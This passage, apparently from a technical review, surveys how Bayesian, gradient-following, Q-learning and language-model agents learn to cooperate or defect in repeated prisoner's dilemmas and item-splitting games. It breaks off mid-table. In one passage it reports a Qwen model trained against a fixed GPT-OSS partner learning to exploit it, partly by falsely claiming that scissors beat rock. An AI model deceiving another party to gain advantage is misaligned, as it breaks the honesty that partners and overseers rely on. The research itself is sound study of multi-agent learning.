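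Meulemans and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For any set of deterministic strategies in any environment, there are beliefs that make each strategy look optimal and that the resulting play never contradicts. Updating beliefs correctly therefore guarantees very little unless the agent also explores.

An agent can explore by Thompson sampling, in which it draws a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true before drawing again. Leike and colleagues prove that agents exploring this way come close to a Nash equilibrium even in an unknown environment, but that equilibrium can still be mutual defection. If two agents started with 5 per cent probability on grim trigger and 95 per cent on always-defect, both would draw grim trigger in only one game in 400. In every other game, at least one would defect in the first round,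 and both would then defect forever.

### How doubt can sustain cooperation

A known last round normally rules out cooperation in equilibrium. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that a small doubt about the partner can reverse this. In their model, one player, the agent, assigns a small probability θ to its partner being able to play only tit-for-tat. Otherwise, the partner maximises its total payoff and knows that the agent is unsure.

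An ordinary partner can pass for a tit-for-tat player as long as it copies the agent's moves. If it defects after the agent has cooperated, it gives itself away, and both players defect for the rest of the game. In normalised payoffs, that defection earns the partner at most 1 + g, followed by nothing. If the partner keeps copying, the agent still has reason to cooperate. By cooperating until its partner first defects, the agent can expect at least θn − ℓ from the n rounds that remain, and a partner that copies the agent's moves always earns nearly the same total as the agent. Copying is therefore better than defecting whenever

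n > 2 + (2(1 + g) + 4ℓ)/θ.

With the standard payoffs and θ = 5 per cent, an ordinary partner always plays tit-for-tat while more than 122 rounds remain. Both kinds of partner behave identically during those rounds, so the agent's estimate stays at 5 per cent. The number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on θ and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. In equilibria where no alternative equilibrium is better for both players, nobody defects while more than 123 rounds remain, so a 1,000-round game starts with at least 877 rounds of mutual cooperation.

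These limits are loose. For one set of payoffs, Kreps and colleagues note that their formula allows defection in the last ten rounds even if the partner is certain to play tit-for-tat, although it should occur only in the last round. Still, their result does not guarantee cooperation in a ten-round game with 5 per cent doubt.

Cooperation lasts until near the end even if the agent knows that its partner is an ordinary player, provided the partner is not sure that the agent knows this. Both then keep up the pretence because both profit from it. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a little doubt about the length of the game can also sustain cooperation, in cases where the number of rounds is not quite common knowledge.

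The type of partner an agent thinks it might face matters more than how likely it thinks that type is. Kreps and colleagues also considered a partner that might enjoy mutual cooperation enough to prefer it to exploiting a cooperator. If only one player's preferences are in doubt, both players still defect throughout. If both are in doubt, long cooperation is possible, but so is defection from the start, because a player who enjoys mutual cooperation will cooperate only if it expects the other to do so. The possibility of a tit-for-tat partner does more to sustain cooperation because a tit-for-tat player rewards cooperation whatever it expects the other to do.

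These results describe equilibrium, in which each player already knows how the other would behave in every case, so they do not show that agents would learn to behave this way. They do reveal a weakness in the two-hypothesis example at the start of this section, where every partner that was not a reciprocator always defected. An agent with only those hypotheses does not consider partners that would cooperate to protect their reputation.

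### Agents that also predict themselves

So far, each agent has treated its own choice as unrelated to its partner's move in the same round. This can be a poor assumption when both agents are copies of the same program. Meulemans and colleagues propose embedded Bayesian agents, whose hypotheses each describe the agent's own behaviour together with its partner's. Such an agent updates on its own moves as well as its observations. When it considers cooperating, it predicts its partner's likely move given that it cooperates itself.

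The main example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Agents care only about the current round (δ = 0), so no conditional strategy can sustain cooperation. Each agent assigns a prior probability α to its partner being an exact copy of itself, and 1 − α to its partner's strategy being drawn independently from the same pool of deterministic strategies.

If the partner is a copy, both will make the same move, so cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1. If the partner is independent, defecting earns 1 more whatever the partner does. The agent should therefore cooperate when it thinks its partner is more likely than not to be a copy. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the probability that the partner is a copy must instead exceed a threshold between 1/3 and 1/2, which depends on how often an independent partner would cooperate.

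Two copies that start below one half will both defect, but each matching move makes them more confident that they are copies. Let m be the share of the pool, by prior weight, that would have made the same moves so far. After a history of matching moves, the probability that the partner is a copy is

α / (α + (1 − α)m).

The probability of a copy exceeds one half when α > m/(1 + m). As the history grows, m falls towards the share of the pool that would keep defecting forever against a defector. Suppose this share is 10 per cent, and half of the other strategies still defecting drop out in each round. The table shows how the probability of a copy changes for two values of α.

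| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Probability of a copy if α = 20% | Probability of a copy if α = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5% |
| 1 | 31% | 9% |
| 2 | 43% | 14% |
| 3 | 54% | 20% |
| Long run | Both cooperate from round 4 | 34% |

With α at 20 per cent, the agents defect three times and then cooperate for good. With α at 5 per cent, the probability never reaches one half and they defect forever. The threshold for α is 0.1/1.1, or about 9 per cent. Mutual defection has the opposite effect here from the one it had on the agents considering grim trigger, because it is evidence that the two agents think alike rather than proof that cooperation is hopeless.

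Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large α on grounds of simplicity, because a world with two identical agents has a description about half as long as that of a world with two different agents of similar complexity. They also point out that real AI agents often come from the same base model, which supports giving similarity some weight. But the example requires an exact copy, and agents from the same base model can differ in their instructions or further training.

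The main objection is that the agent relies on evidential reasoning. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best evidence of a good outcome. Causal decision theory considers only what an action causes, and the agent's move does not cause its partner's move in the same round. On the causal view, the agent should defect even against a known copy, since defecting raises its payoff by 1 whatever the copy does. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential approach partly because it allows this kind of cooperation, and partly because today's large predictive models estimate what tends to accompany an action and do not easily represent interventions. The researchers also show that an ordinary Bayesian agent would cooperate in the same way if it believed that its environment copied its moves, but they call that belief causally incorrect.

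Designers risk building an agent that overestimates how closely its partner resembles it. In the example, a partner that behaves identically for a while and then defects can exploit the agent only once, because after one mismatch the agent assigns zero probability to the partner being a copy. The same rule means that a single accidental defection would end cooperation between two real copies.

### What a designer can set

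The prior is the easiest thing to change, and it may decide the outcome on its own. It is probably too pessimistic if copies of the agent defect on each other from the first round but cooperate throughout when the designer slightly raises the weight on reciprocators. If it is too optimistic, the agent repeatedly loses the opening round to partners that defect. In the grim-trigger example at δ = 0.9, wrongly cooperating loses 1 point and wrongly defecting loses 16, so a designer who is unsure should lean towards optimism. A sequence model that infers its partner during play has no explicit prior to adjust, so the designer changes its training partners instead.

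If the list of hypotheses is too narrow, the agent keeps making bad predictions. When a partner does not randomise and the agent gave the partner's true strategy a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, at most nine of the partner's moves can surprise the agent, in the sense that the agent gave them a probability of one half or less. A tenth surprise means that the strategy is missing from the list, had a lower prior, or includes randomness. The clearest warning is a move to which every hypothesis gave zero probability. Meulemans and colleagues note that including a hypothesis of uniformly random behaviour is enough to prevent this, because it gives every history some probability. Bayes' rule then remains usable, but the agent also needs hypotheses in which a partner defects by accident or returns to cooperation. Otherwise it may keep treating one defection as final.

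Too little exploration is harder to notice because the agent's predictions look accurate. It expects defection, sees defection and earns 1 point a round, but never learns how its partner would respond to cooperation. The test that loses the fewest points is to cooperate once, which loses 1 point against a partner that defects. A tit-for-tat partner then cooperates in the next round, while a grim-trigger partner that has already seen a defection does not. Exploring by defecting during mutual cooperation is far riskier at δ = 0.9, since it loses 0.7 points against tit-for-tat but 16 against grim trigger.

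## Predicting what gradient-following agents will do

For belief-updating agents, the prior largely determined whether they cooperated. A gradient-following agent has no explicit beliefs about its partner. It adjusts its strategy step by step to earn more against the partners it currently meets. Whether these adjustments lead towards cooperation depends mainly on how strongly its partners respond to its own moves.

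### The reciprocity threshold

Wolfe and Plotkin derive a simple condition for the donation game, in which cooperating costs c and gives the partner b. Let r = p − q again be the partner's degree of reciprocity, where q is its chance of cooperating after a defection. If the agent cooperates in a share x of the rounds of a long game, the partner cooperates in a share

y = q + rx.

The agent's average payoff per round is then

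by − cx = bq + (br − c)x.

The agent controls only x. One more cooperative move lowers its payoff by c but leads the partner to make r more cooperative moves on average, which adds br. Cooperating more therefore raises the agent's payoff when r is above c/b and lowers it when r is below c/b. When r equals c/b, the agent's payoff is the same whatever it does.

If b = 2 and c = 1, the threshold for r is 1/2. A tit-for-tat partner (r = 1) returns 2 points for each point the agent gives up to cooperate. A partner that cooperates 90 per cent of the time after cooperation and 60 per cent after defection has r = 0.3 and returns 0.6 points. The gradient leads the agent to defect against this partner, although the partner cooperates in most rounds.

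The partner's response comes one round later, so discounting raises the threshold for r to c/(δb). Against tit-for-tat, a player therefore does better by cooperating when δ is above c/b, which is the donation game's equilibrium threshold. In the standard example with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player loses 1 or 2 points by cooperating and gains 3 or 4 when the partner cooperates. Without discounting, the threshold for r is therefore between 1/4 and 2/3, depending on how often the two players cooperate.

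An agent can cooperate more by raising either its own p or its own q. Its p matters only after the partner has cooperated, and its q only after the partner has defected. The gradient has a part for each:

- for p, y(br − c)/(1 − r′r)
- for q, (1 − y)(br − c)/(1 − r′r)

Here r′ is the agent's own degree of reciprocity. Against any one partner, p and q rise or fall together, but at different speeds. If the partner cooperates in 1 per cent of rounds, q changes 99 times as fast as p. The divisor makes the gradient steeper when both players reciprocate, because each extra cooperative move prompts more cooperative moves in reply.

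### Why random partners favour defection

Suppose that the partner's p and q are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The partner is then as likely to reward cooperation as to punish it to the same degree, so r averages zero. If the agent cooperates at a fixed rate x, the partner cooperates half the time on average whatever x is, so the agent's expected payoff is b/2 − cx, which falls as x rises. In short, learning agents default to defection because their partners have not yet learned to reward cooperation at the start of training.

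An agent that reciprocates does slightly better, because its gradient gives more weight to partners that also reciprocate. Wolfe and Plotkin calculated the exact gradient against uniformly random partners for c/b = 1/2 and found that it lowers both p and q from every starting strategy, including tit-for-tat. But setting their formula to zero shows that an agent already playing tit-for-tat would move towards cooperation if c/b were below about 0.28.

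If every agent's strategy is unconditional, r is always zero, whatever the agents learn. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) prove in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* that a population of such agents converges to pure defection, whether they keep their partners or change them every round.

Cooperation can return if agents keep a partner only after both have cooperated. An agent that cooperates is then more likely to keep a cooperative partner. In two-round episodes, cooperating in the first round raises the next partner's expected rate of cooperation by the variance of that rate across the population. This variance rewards cooperation as reciprocity would, but it is zero if all agents cooperate at the same rate. Because the agent bears the cost c in both rounds but gains only in the second, the variance must exceed 2c/b for cooperation to be worthwhile.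 The variance of a probability is at most 1/4, so b must be more than eight times c, though longer episodes relax this requirement.

### How varied learning rates change the outcome

Variety can also help when agents play conditional strategies and cannot choose their partners. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated populations of 2,500 agents with c/b = 1/2. Each agent started with random p and q and, at every learning step, followed the gradient of its average payoff against the whole population. In one population, all agents had the same learning rate, which sets how far an agent moves for a given gradient. In the other, learning rates varied around the same average. A small error rate kept every p and q between 0.001 and 0.999.

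In both populations, q, which Wolfe and Plotkin call forgiveness, first fell to its minimum in every agent. For a time only p changed, and then the populations diverged.

| | Equal learning rates | Varied learning rates |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.2 | 0.01 to 0.39 |
| p when forgiveness reaches its minimum | Higher average, lower maximum | Lower average, higher maximum |
| Final strategy | Always-defect | Close to generous tit-for-tat, with q near 1/2 |
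| Final payoff per round | Near 0 | Near b − c |

Slow learners account for the difference. At the start, partners cooperate about half the time, so the gradient lowers p and q at similar speeds. The fast learners soon defect almost always, while a slow learner that began with a high p has barely changed. It now faces mostly defectors, and against a population of pure defectors q falls 999 times as fast as p. The slow learner therefore loses its forgiveness (q) but keeps most of its p, and ends up close to tit-for-tat. With equal learning rates, no agents lag behind, and the highest values of p disappear.

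A few reciprocal agents can start a recovery, because they respond mostly to each other. Suppose nobody forgives, some agents have p = 0.9 and the rest always defect. With c/b = 1/2, the formulas above imply that one reciprocal partner pushes another reciprocal agent's p up about 42 times as strongly as one defector pushes it down. Reciprocal agents therefore become more cooperative if they make up more than about 2 per cent of the population, whereas defectors do so only if reciprocal agents make up at least about 40 per cent. In the simulation, too, agents near tit-for-tat began to forgive before any agent had left always-defect.

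To test whether the early phase decides the outcome, Wolfe and Plotkin changed the learning rates once forgiveness had reached its minimum. The population that had started with varied rates still reached generous tit-for-tat after they switched it to low, equal rates. When they gave the other population varied rates, it still ended up at always-defect.

### What the proofs cover

The collapse into defection is better established than the recovery. For a population whose forgiveness is at its minimum, Wolfe and Plotkin prove that a condition on the distribution of p guarantees always-defect. This condition holds whenever every agent's degree of reciprocity is below c/b. They also prove that another condition guarantees tit-for-tat, but only if forgiveness stays at its minimum, and agents would start to forgive again on the way.

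Neither simulated population met either condition when its forgiveness first reached the minimum. The population with equal rates met the condition for always-defect by step 1,900, so from then on it was certain to end at always-defect. Only the simulation shows that the other population moves to generous tit-for-tat.

Generous tit-for-tat is also easy to disturb. At c/b = 1/2 it forgives half of all defections, which puts r exactly at the threshold. If all agents share a strategy and become slightly too forgiving, r falls below c/b and every gradient points towards defection. Wolfe and Plotkin prove that agents with equal, sufficiently low learning rates cannot recover from this. They also ran 500 simulations per group, randomly disturbing some or all of the agents, and populations always recovered if their learning rates varied but never if the rates were equal.

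Population size also matters. With 1,000 agents, almost every run at a given setting ended the same way, but with ten agents the results were often mixed. Adding random noise to the learning steps also brought large populations with equal rates to something like generous tit-for-tat, but it did not help isolated pairs. Of 1,000 noisy pairs, 98.9 per cent fell below 5 per cent cooperation, and the rest stayed near full cooperation.

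### Two learners on their own

In self-play, both players share a strategy and a learning rate, so neither can learn from a slower or more reciprocal partner. If the shared p and q start at random and c/b = 1/2, r exceeds the threshold in one case in eight. In the other seven cases, Wolfe and Plotkin's proof rules out a return to generous tit-for-tat if the learning rate is low enough.

Separate learners do no better. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) simulated pairs of learners whose moves could depend on both players' last moves. Each learner tried small random changes to its strategy and kept those that raised its own payoff. With b = 2 and c = 1, about 6 per cent of 100,000 random starts ended in mutual cooperation, and most of the others ended in mutual defection. Pairs that started from mutual defection stayed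 there.

*Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar figure for ordinary policy gradient, the standard form of gradient-following reinforcement learning, which reached cooperation in 8 per cent of prisoner's dilemma runs. In the stag hunt, where cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator but risky if the partner might defect, it reached cooperation from only 27 per cent of starting points. This suggests that doubt about whether a partner will cooperate can lead learners to defect even when they have no temptation to exploit a cooperator.

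More complex games and larger networks did not remove the problem. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) showed this early on in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*. In their game Coins, two players move around a small board and earn 1 point for each coin they collect, but taking a coin of the other player's colour costs that player 2 points. In 100 self-play training runs, agents rewarded for their own score learned to take every coin. They averaged about 2 points a game, compared with 68 for agents trained on the sum of both scores. In 18 runs of a version of Pong in which scoring earned 1 point and cost the other player 2, selfish agents also learned to compete, while agents trained on the joint score gently passed the ball back and forth.

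Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained simple strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma under conditions that should have favoured cooperation. The players began as if they had just cooperated, and each game had a 95 per cent chance of continuing after every round. Their possible strategies included tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift. Learning reliably led to cooperation only under payoffs that made cooperating the better move even in a single round.

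### Language models that start out cooperative

Language models start with strategies learned from human writing and from training in how to treat people, rather than with random ones. Piche and colleagues tested whether this keeps them from learning to defect, using open Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models in self-play with a multi-agent form of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which reinforces moves that lead to better results than the average of comparable games. Each agent's reward was its own score.

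Besides the prisoner's dilemma described at the start, the models played two games about dividing items. In Split No-Comm, both players know how much each of them values some hats, books and balls, and each proposes how many to keep. In Trust-and-Split, they divide ten coins. Private rock-paper-scissors hands determine which player values each coin at 10 points and which values it at 1. The players exchange messages before making their proposals. If the players ask for more than is available in total, the game divides the items in proportion to their proposals. The table gives the average points per player per round.

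| Game | Greedy play | Both greedy | Both cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect | 1 | 3 |
| Split No-Comm | Demand all of every item | 82.5 | 127.5 |
| Trust-and-Split | Demand all the coins | 27.5 | 50 |

In all three games, every model family ended at the greedy score. In the two games about dividing items, the Qwen models briefly rose above the greedy score and then fell back, while the Llama and Gemma models started with low scores and went straight to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents honestly told each other which hand they held but then demanded all the coins.

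The threshold may explain why cooperative habits gave so little protection. The models began the prisoner's dilemma with scores above 1, so they sometimes cooperated, but a partner has a reason to cooperate only if the models' cooperation depends on its own. Piche and colleagues did not report r for the untrained models, so this explanation is a conjecture. Models with stronger reciprocal habits might start above the threshold.

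Their experiments with fixed partners fit it, however. In Trust-and-Split, a Qwen model trained against an unchanging copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort, began to exploit it after about 50 training steps, partly by claiming that scissors beat rock. The same kind of training led the learner to cooperate when its fixed partner retaliated. The researchers had produced that partner with a method called Advantage Alignment.

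### Unpredictable partners

Evolutionary simulations also link defection to partners whose behaviour is hard to predict. In *Critical dynamics in the evolution of stochastic strategies*, Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010) placed 1,024 players on a grid, and each repeatedly played its eight neighbours for the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. After every round, the simulation replaced some players with offspring of successful ones, and random mutations changed some of the offspring's probabilities of cooperating.

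When replacement and mutation were rare, players evolved to cooperate 99 per cent of the time after mutual cooperation but 23 per cent after a partner exploited them. When either was frequent enough, they evolved to defect. Changing the mutation rate partway through a run could switch the population from defection to cooperation and back. When players could base their moves on the last two rounds instead of just the last one, cooperation survived at higher mutation rates.

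These players evolved instead of following gradients, but the threshold suggests an explanation. A mutation replaces a probability with a random number, which weakens reciprocity on average. A partner can also be replaced before it responds. Both effects reduce the return on cooperating.

Randomness in how agents learn can have the opposite effect. *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning* (Galla, 2011) studied two learners choosing between always-defect, always-cooperate and tit-for-tat for ten-round games. Only always-defect was strictly the best reply to itself. With perfect memory, the learners settled near always-defect. When older observations gradually lost weight, a second stable outcome with much more cooperation could appear, although learners that forgot too quickly played almost at random. If the learners updated after only a few observations, random sampling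 errors could keep them cycling between cooperation and defection.

Noise favours defection when it weakens the link between an agent's move and its partner's response, but it can also keep learners from settling on always-defect, as it did in Wolfe and Plotkin's large populations.

### When selfish learning loses

An agent can also earn more in the long run by pursuing more than its own payoff while it learns. McAvoy and colleagues designed a learning rule that balances efficiency and fairness. The learner usually accepts changes that raise the two players' total payoff when their payoffs are close, and gives more weight to changes that narrow the gap as it widens.

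Against a selfish partner, this combination tends to produce reciprocity. Starting from mutual defection, the learner occasionally cooperates because it values efficiency, while its concern for fairness limits how far the partner can exploit it. Once the learner's cooperation depends strongly enough on the partner's, the selfish partner gains by cooperating too. Most such pairs ended up cooperating, even when they started from mutual defection. Both concerns are necessary, because selfish partners exploited a learner that valued only efficiency, and learners that valued only fairness reached equal but low payoffs.

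The learning rules then competed, with the more successful rule becoming more common. With b = 2 and c = 1, selfish learning won if players had fewer than about 20 learning steps to adapt to each other. With about 60 or more, the fair and efficient rule could take over even from a very small initial share. A designer who judges learning rules by short trials may therefore choose the wrong one. Using the fair and efficient rule also requires knowing the partner's payoffs, which a real agent may have to estimate.

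Selfish learning doesn't fully describe people either. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people unknowingly played against a computer. They would have earned the most by cooperating in every round against either of the computer's two main strategies, but one strategy gave the computer a larger share of the gains. Cooperation rose from about 31 to 85 per cent against the generous strategy but stayed at about a third against the unequal one.

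### A checklist for training

1. Measure the partners' reciprocity. Cooperate and defect at random against each partner, then compare how often it cooperates after each move. With 100 observations of each, the standard error of r is at most about 0.07. Use many short games, since a grim-trigger partner stops responding after the first defection.
2. Compare the results with c/(δb), or with c/b for long games without discounting. If the average r is below the threshold, an agent with an unconditional strategy will learn to cooperate less. An agent that already reciprocates may still learn to cooperate if enough of its partners do the same, so look at the whole distribution as well.
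3. When training a large population, vary the learning rates and make sure that some slow learners start close to tit-for-tat. Slow learning can preserve reciprocity but cannot create it. There is no comparable evidence that varied rates help an isolated pair.
4. Track p and q separately, because average payoffs can look equally poor in a population that will recover and one that will not. Forgiveness fell first in both of Wolfe and Plotkin's populations, so a falling q is only an early warning. If q has reached its minimum and every agent's r is below c/b, more of the same training will end in always-defect.

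## Predicting what value-learning agents will do

Value-learning agents usually make the move they estimate to be worth more. Two such agents can learn to punish defection and then return to cooperation, even if both begin by always defecting. Whether they do depends on the payoffs, δ, and settings the designer chooses, such as the agents' initial estimates.

### How Q-learning works

A Q-learning agent that remembers one round keeps a table of eight numbers, one for each of the two moves after each of the four possible outcomes of the last round. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the discounted total the agent will earn if it makes move a after outcome s and then always makes the move with the highest estimate. After each round, the agent corrects only the entry it has just used:

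new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [payoff + δ × highest Q after the new outcome]

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose α = 0.1, δ = 0.9 and both players keep defecting, so each earns the standard payoff of 1. If the agent values defection after mutual defection at 12, the term in brackets is 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8, so the estimate falls to 11.98. It keeps falling towards 10, the true value of earning 1 point a round.

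With a small probability ε, the agent explores by making the move with the lower estimated value. Without exploration, it would never correct its estimate of a move it has stopped making.

### Where the estimates can settle

Bertrand and colleagues study self-play in which both players use the same table. Only three strategies can then be resting points, where further play no longer changes the estimates on average: always-defect, grim trigger, and win-stay, lose-shift. Always-defect is a resting point at any δ. Win-stay, lose-shift is one only if the players explore little and δ > g, which rules it out in the standard example.

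Tit-for-tat is not on the list, for the same reason that it is generally not a subgame perfect equilibrium. A tit-for-tat partner responds only to the agent's last move, so an agent that has just cooperated faces the same choice whether its partner cooperated or defected last round. Tit-for-tat would have the agent cooperate in the first case and defect in the second, but the agent's value estimates could support this only if cooperating and defecting were worth exactly the same.

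Grim trigger is a resting point of the learning process, but it is hard to maintain while the agents explore. One exploratory defection makes both agents defect, and they return to cooperation only if both explore in the same round. With an exploration rate of ε = 0.01, that happens about once in 10,000 rounds.

### From always-defect to cooperation

Bertrand and colleagues prove that a pair can leave always-defect if its starting estimates are optimistic enough. In their main example, T = 3.8, R = 3.6, P = 2, S = 1.8 and δ = 0.6. (They describe these payoffs with a parameter g = 1.8, which is not the g used here.) Players give up little by cooperating in this game, since g and ℓ are both 0.125 in the normalised form.

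The players start by defecting after every outcome and do not explore. Mutual defection is worth 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5, so if their estimate for defecting is above 5, it falls as they keep defecting. Their estimate for cooperating stays the same because they have not tried it, and it eventually exceeds their estimate for defecting.

The table shows one case with α = 0.1. After mutual defection, the agents initially value defecting at 6.5 and cooperating at 6. After mutual cooperation, they value defecting at 8 and cooperating at 7.

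| Rounds | What both players do | Estimate that changes their behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Defect | Defecting after mutual defection falls from 6.5 to just under 6 |
| 11–24 | Alternate between cooperating and defecting | Defecting after mutual cooperation falls from 8 to just under 7 |
| 25 onwards | Cooperate | Cooperating after mutual cooperation rises from 7 towards 9 |

In rounds 11 to 24, the agents play lose-shift, which cooperates only after mutual defection. From round 25, they play win-stay, lose-shift.

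The theorem requires two starting estimates to lie within certain ranges. One limit of these ranges is (P + δR)/(1 − δ²), or 6.5 here, which is the value of alternating between mutual defection and mutual cooperation, starting with defection.

- The estimate for cooperating after mutual defection must be above P/(1 − δ) and below the value of alternating, so between 5 and 6.5. If it is below 5, the estimate for defecting never falls far enough and the agents defect forever.
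- The estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation must be above the value of alternating and below R/(1 − δ), so between 6.5 and 9. It must also exceed the estimate for defecting after mutual defection. If it is below 6.5, the agents can keep alternating forever. If it is above 9, cooperating lowers it, and the agents may switch back to defecting.

Exploration weakens the guarantee. If α and ε are small enough, the agents reach either the win-stay, lose-shift policy or the lose-shift policy with high probability. Bertrand and colleagues ran 100 simulations for each combination of α and ε. Cooperation was more likely when both were small, and no run produced cooperation at ε = 0.2.

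In deep Q-learning, a neural network replaces the table, so the designer cannot easily set the starting estimates. Bertrand and colleagues suggest first training the agent against a partner that moves at random. This teaches always-defect (see the first section), but it also produces optimistic estimates, because a random partner cooperates half the time. In the example, defecting on such a partner is worth 7.25, and cooperating once before defecting is worth 7.05. If two agents started self-play with these values in a table and α = 0.1, they would defect for three rounds, alternate for six and then cooperate. These values lie outside the theorem's ranges, so starting within those ranges is sufficient for cooperation but not necessary.

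In five test runs of this approach with a small network, the agents reached win-stay, lose-shift after an average of about 6,000 training steps in self-play.

All these results rely on both players sharing a table or network, which makes them change strategy together. If they had separate tables and one began cooperating first, the cooperator would earn 1.8, which would usually lower its estimate for cooperating, while its partner would earn 3.8 and raise its estimate for defecting. Both changes favour defection. However, Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) in which separate learners cooperated most of the time, although they kept changing strategies.

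### Separate learners compared with people

Sandholm and Crites studied Q-learning in the repeated prisoner's dilemma in 1996, but without varying the payoffs or δ. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, varied both, using three values of R, four of δ and memories of one, two or three rounds. They took the other payoffs from Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment. For each of the 36 combinations, they trained 1,000 pairs of agents, each with its own table. The agents gradually explored less, and training ended once neither agent's strategy had changed for a billion rounds.

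In the main simulations, agents never cooperated when no equilibrium supported cooperation, and they rarely did so when a cooperative equilibrium existed but was not risk-dominant. Cooperation fell by about 5 percentage points for each 0.1 increase in p*. Even in the most favourable games, average cooperation did not exceed 60 per cent.

Kasberger and colleagues compared these results with existing laboratory data and new experiments with 240 people. The table shows how much more often people cooperated than algorithms with one round of memory did. Through random moves alone, the agents visited each entry in their value tables about 20 times under limited exploration and about 1,000 times under extensive exploration.

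| δ | R | p* | People's lead, limited exploration (points) | People's lead, extensive exploration (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48 | 0.38 | 42 | 45 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 0.27 | 59 | 60 |
| 0.75 | 48 | 0.16 | 37 | 41 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 0.09 | 41 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 48 | 0.06 | 23 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 0.05 | 27 | −2 |
| 0.95 | 48 | 0.03 | 28 | −4 |

Although cooperation was risk-dominant at δ = 0.75 and R = 40, the algorithms almost never cooperated, while people did in about 60 per cent of rounds. The algorithms matched people's cooperation rate only when p* was very low and exploration was extensive. With two rounds of memory, they cooperated more than people by 11 to 14 percentage points in the last three games. At δ = 0.9 and R = 40, however, extensive exploration halved the cooperation rate of agents with one round of memory, from about 40 to 20 per cent.

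A low p* is not enough if the agents cannot learn a sufficiently long punishment. A player that defects gains g once, then loses 1 in each round of mutual defection that follows. Punishing for n rounds therefore deters defection only if

g < δ + δ² + … + δⁿ.

At R = 32, g is 2.57. At δ = 0.95, the right-hand side is 0.95 for one round of punishment, 1.85 for two and 2.71 for three, so it takes three rounds to deter defection. This fits the results with extensive exploration, where agents with three rounds of memory cooperated about 12 points more than agents with one, while a second round of memory added almost nothing. At δ = 0.9, even three rounds of punishment are too few, and longer memory made no difference. Grim trigger would deter defection in both games with one round of memory, but the algorithms hardly ever learned it.

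People and algorithms also used different strategies. In the new experiments, variants of tit-for-tat and grim trigger accounted for 83 to 95 per cent of people's estimated strategies. Algorithms with one round of memory mostly learned always-defect, tit-for-tat, lose-shift or win-stay-lose-shift. They could learn tit-for-tat because separate learners need not use the same strategy, and because, as exploration fades, they stop correcting their estimates for outcomes that no longer occur.

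Lose-shift was the most common strategy when exploration was limited, R = 48, and δ ≥ 0.9. Two agents using it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so an average cooperation rate near half may reflect this regular alternation. More exploration made win-stay, lose-shift more common.

### When exploration helps cooperation

Learning rates and δ can also determine how much agents cooperate. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes two-player simulations that produced high cooperation, low cooperation or complete defection, depending on these two settings. In the simulations that sustained cooperation, the players used win-stay, lose-shift.

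Cooperation can last even if agents keep exploring. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) compares how stable win-stay, lose-shift and always-defect are under continued exploration. After one exploratory defection, a win-stay, lose-shift pair defects together for one round and then returns to cooperation. An always-defect pair returns to defection just as quickly after one agent explores by cooperating, so which strategy lasts depends on how these disturbances change the agents' value estimates.

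Exploration can also help agents escape early habits, as Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, show. Their agents use actor–critic learning, which keeps value estimates but adjusts the strategy separately. Let z be the strength of an agent's preference for cooperation, measured as the logarithm of its odds of cooperating, and D the amount by which cooperating is currently worth more than defecting. The preference changes at the rate

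D − ηz,

where η is the strength of exploration. If η is zero, a past advantage can influence behaviour indefinitely. If η is positive, a preference for defection fades unless defecting continues to be worth more.

Geng and colleagues applied this to a donation game with b = 5, c = 1 and δ = 0.9. Any defection damages the environment, and nobody earns anything until it recovers, which takes 20 rounds on average. At η = 0.5, only about half of the possible starting strategies led to cooperation. At η = 1.5, all of them did, but much stronger exploration weakened the preference for cooperation. The agents did not have to learn to punish defection, because defection already stopped everyone's earnings. Cooperation was therefore already worthwhile, and exploration helped the agents find it.

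### Cooperation without memory

A Q-learning agent without memory keeps only two value estimates, one for cooperating and one for defecting. It cannot respond directly to its partner's last move, but two such agents can still cooperate for long periods because their estimates tend to rise and fall together.

*Q-learning with biased policy rules* (Compte, 2023) studied this with T = 2.5, R = 2, P = 1 and S = −0.5, scaling the estimates to payoffs per round. When each player's higher estimate is between 1 and 2, mutual cooperation raises the estimate for cooperating and mutual defection lowers the estimate for defecting, so either outcome makes both players more inclined to cooperate. If only one player defects, its estimate for defecting rises and its partner's estimate for cooperating falls, so both become more inclined to defect. Because every outcome pushes both players in the same direction,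 they can switch to cooperation at about the same time.

This stops working once their estimates have fallen to about 1, the payoff for mutual defection. A player that cooperates alone earns −0.5, so both must cooperate in the same round, often several times. The table shows the percentage of simulated pairs that escaped defection at least once in 10,000 rounds. ε is the chance of choosing a move at random.

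| α | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
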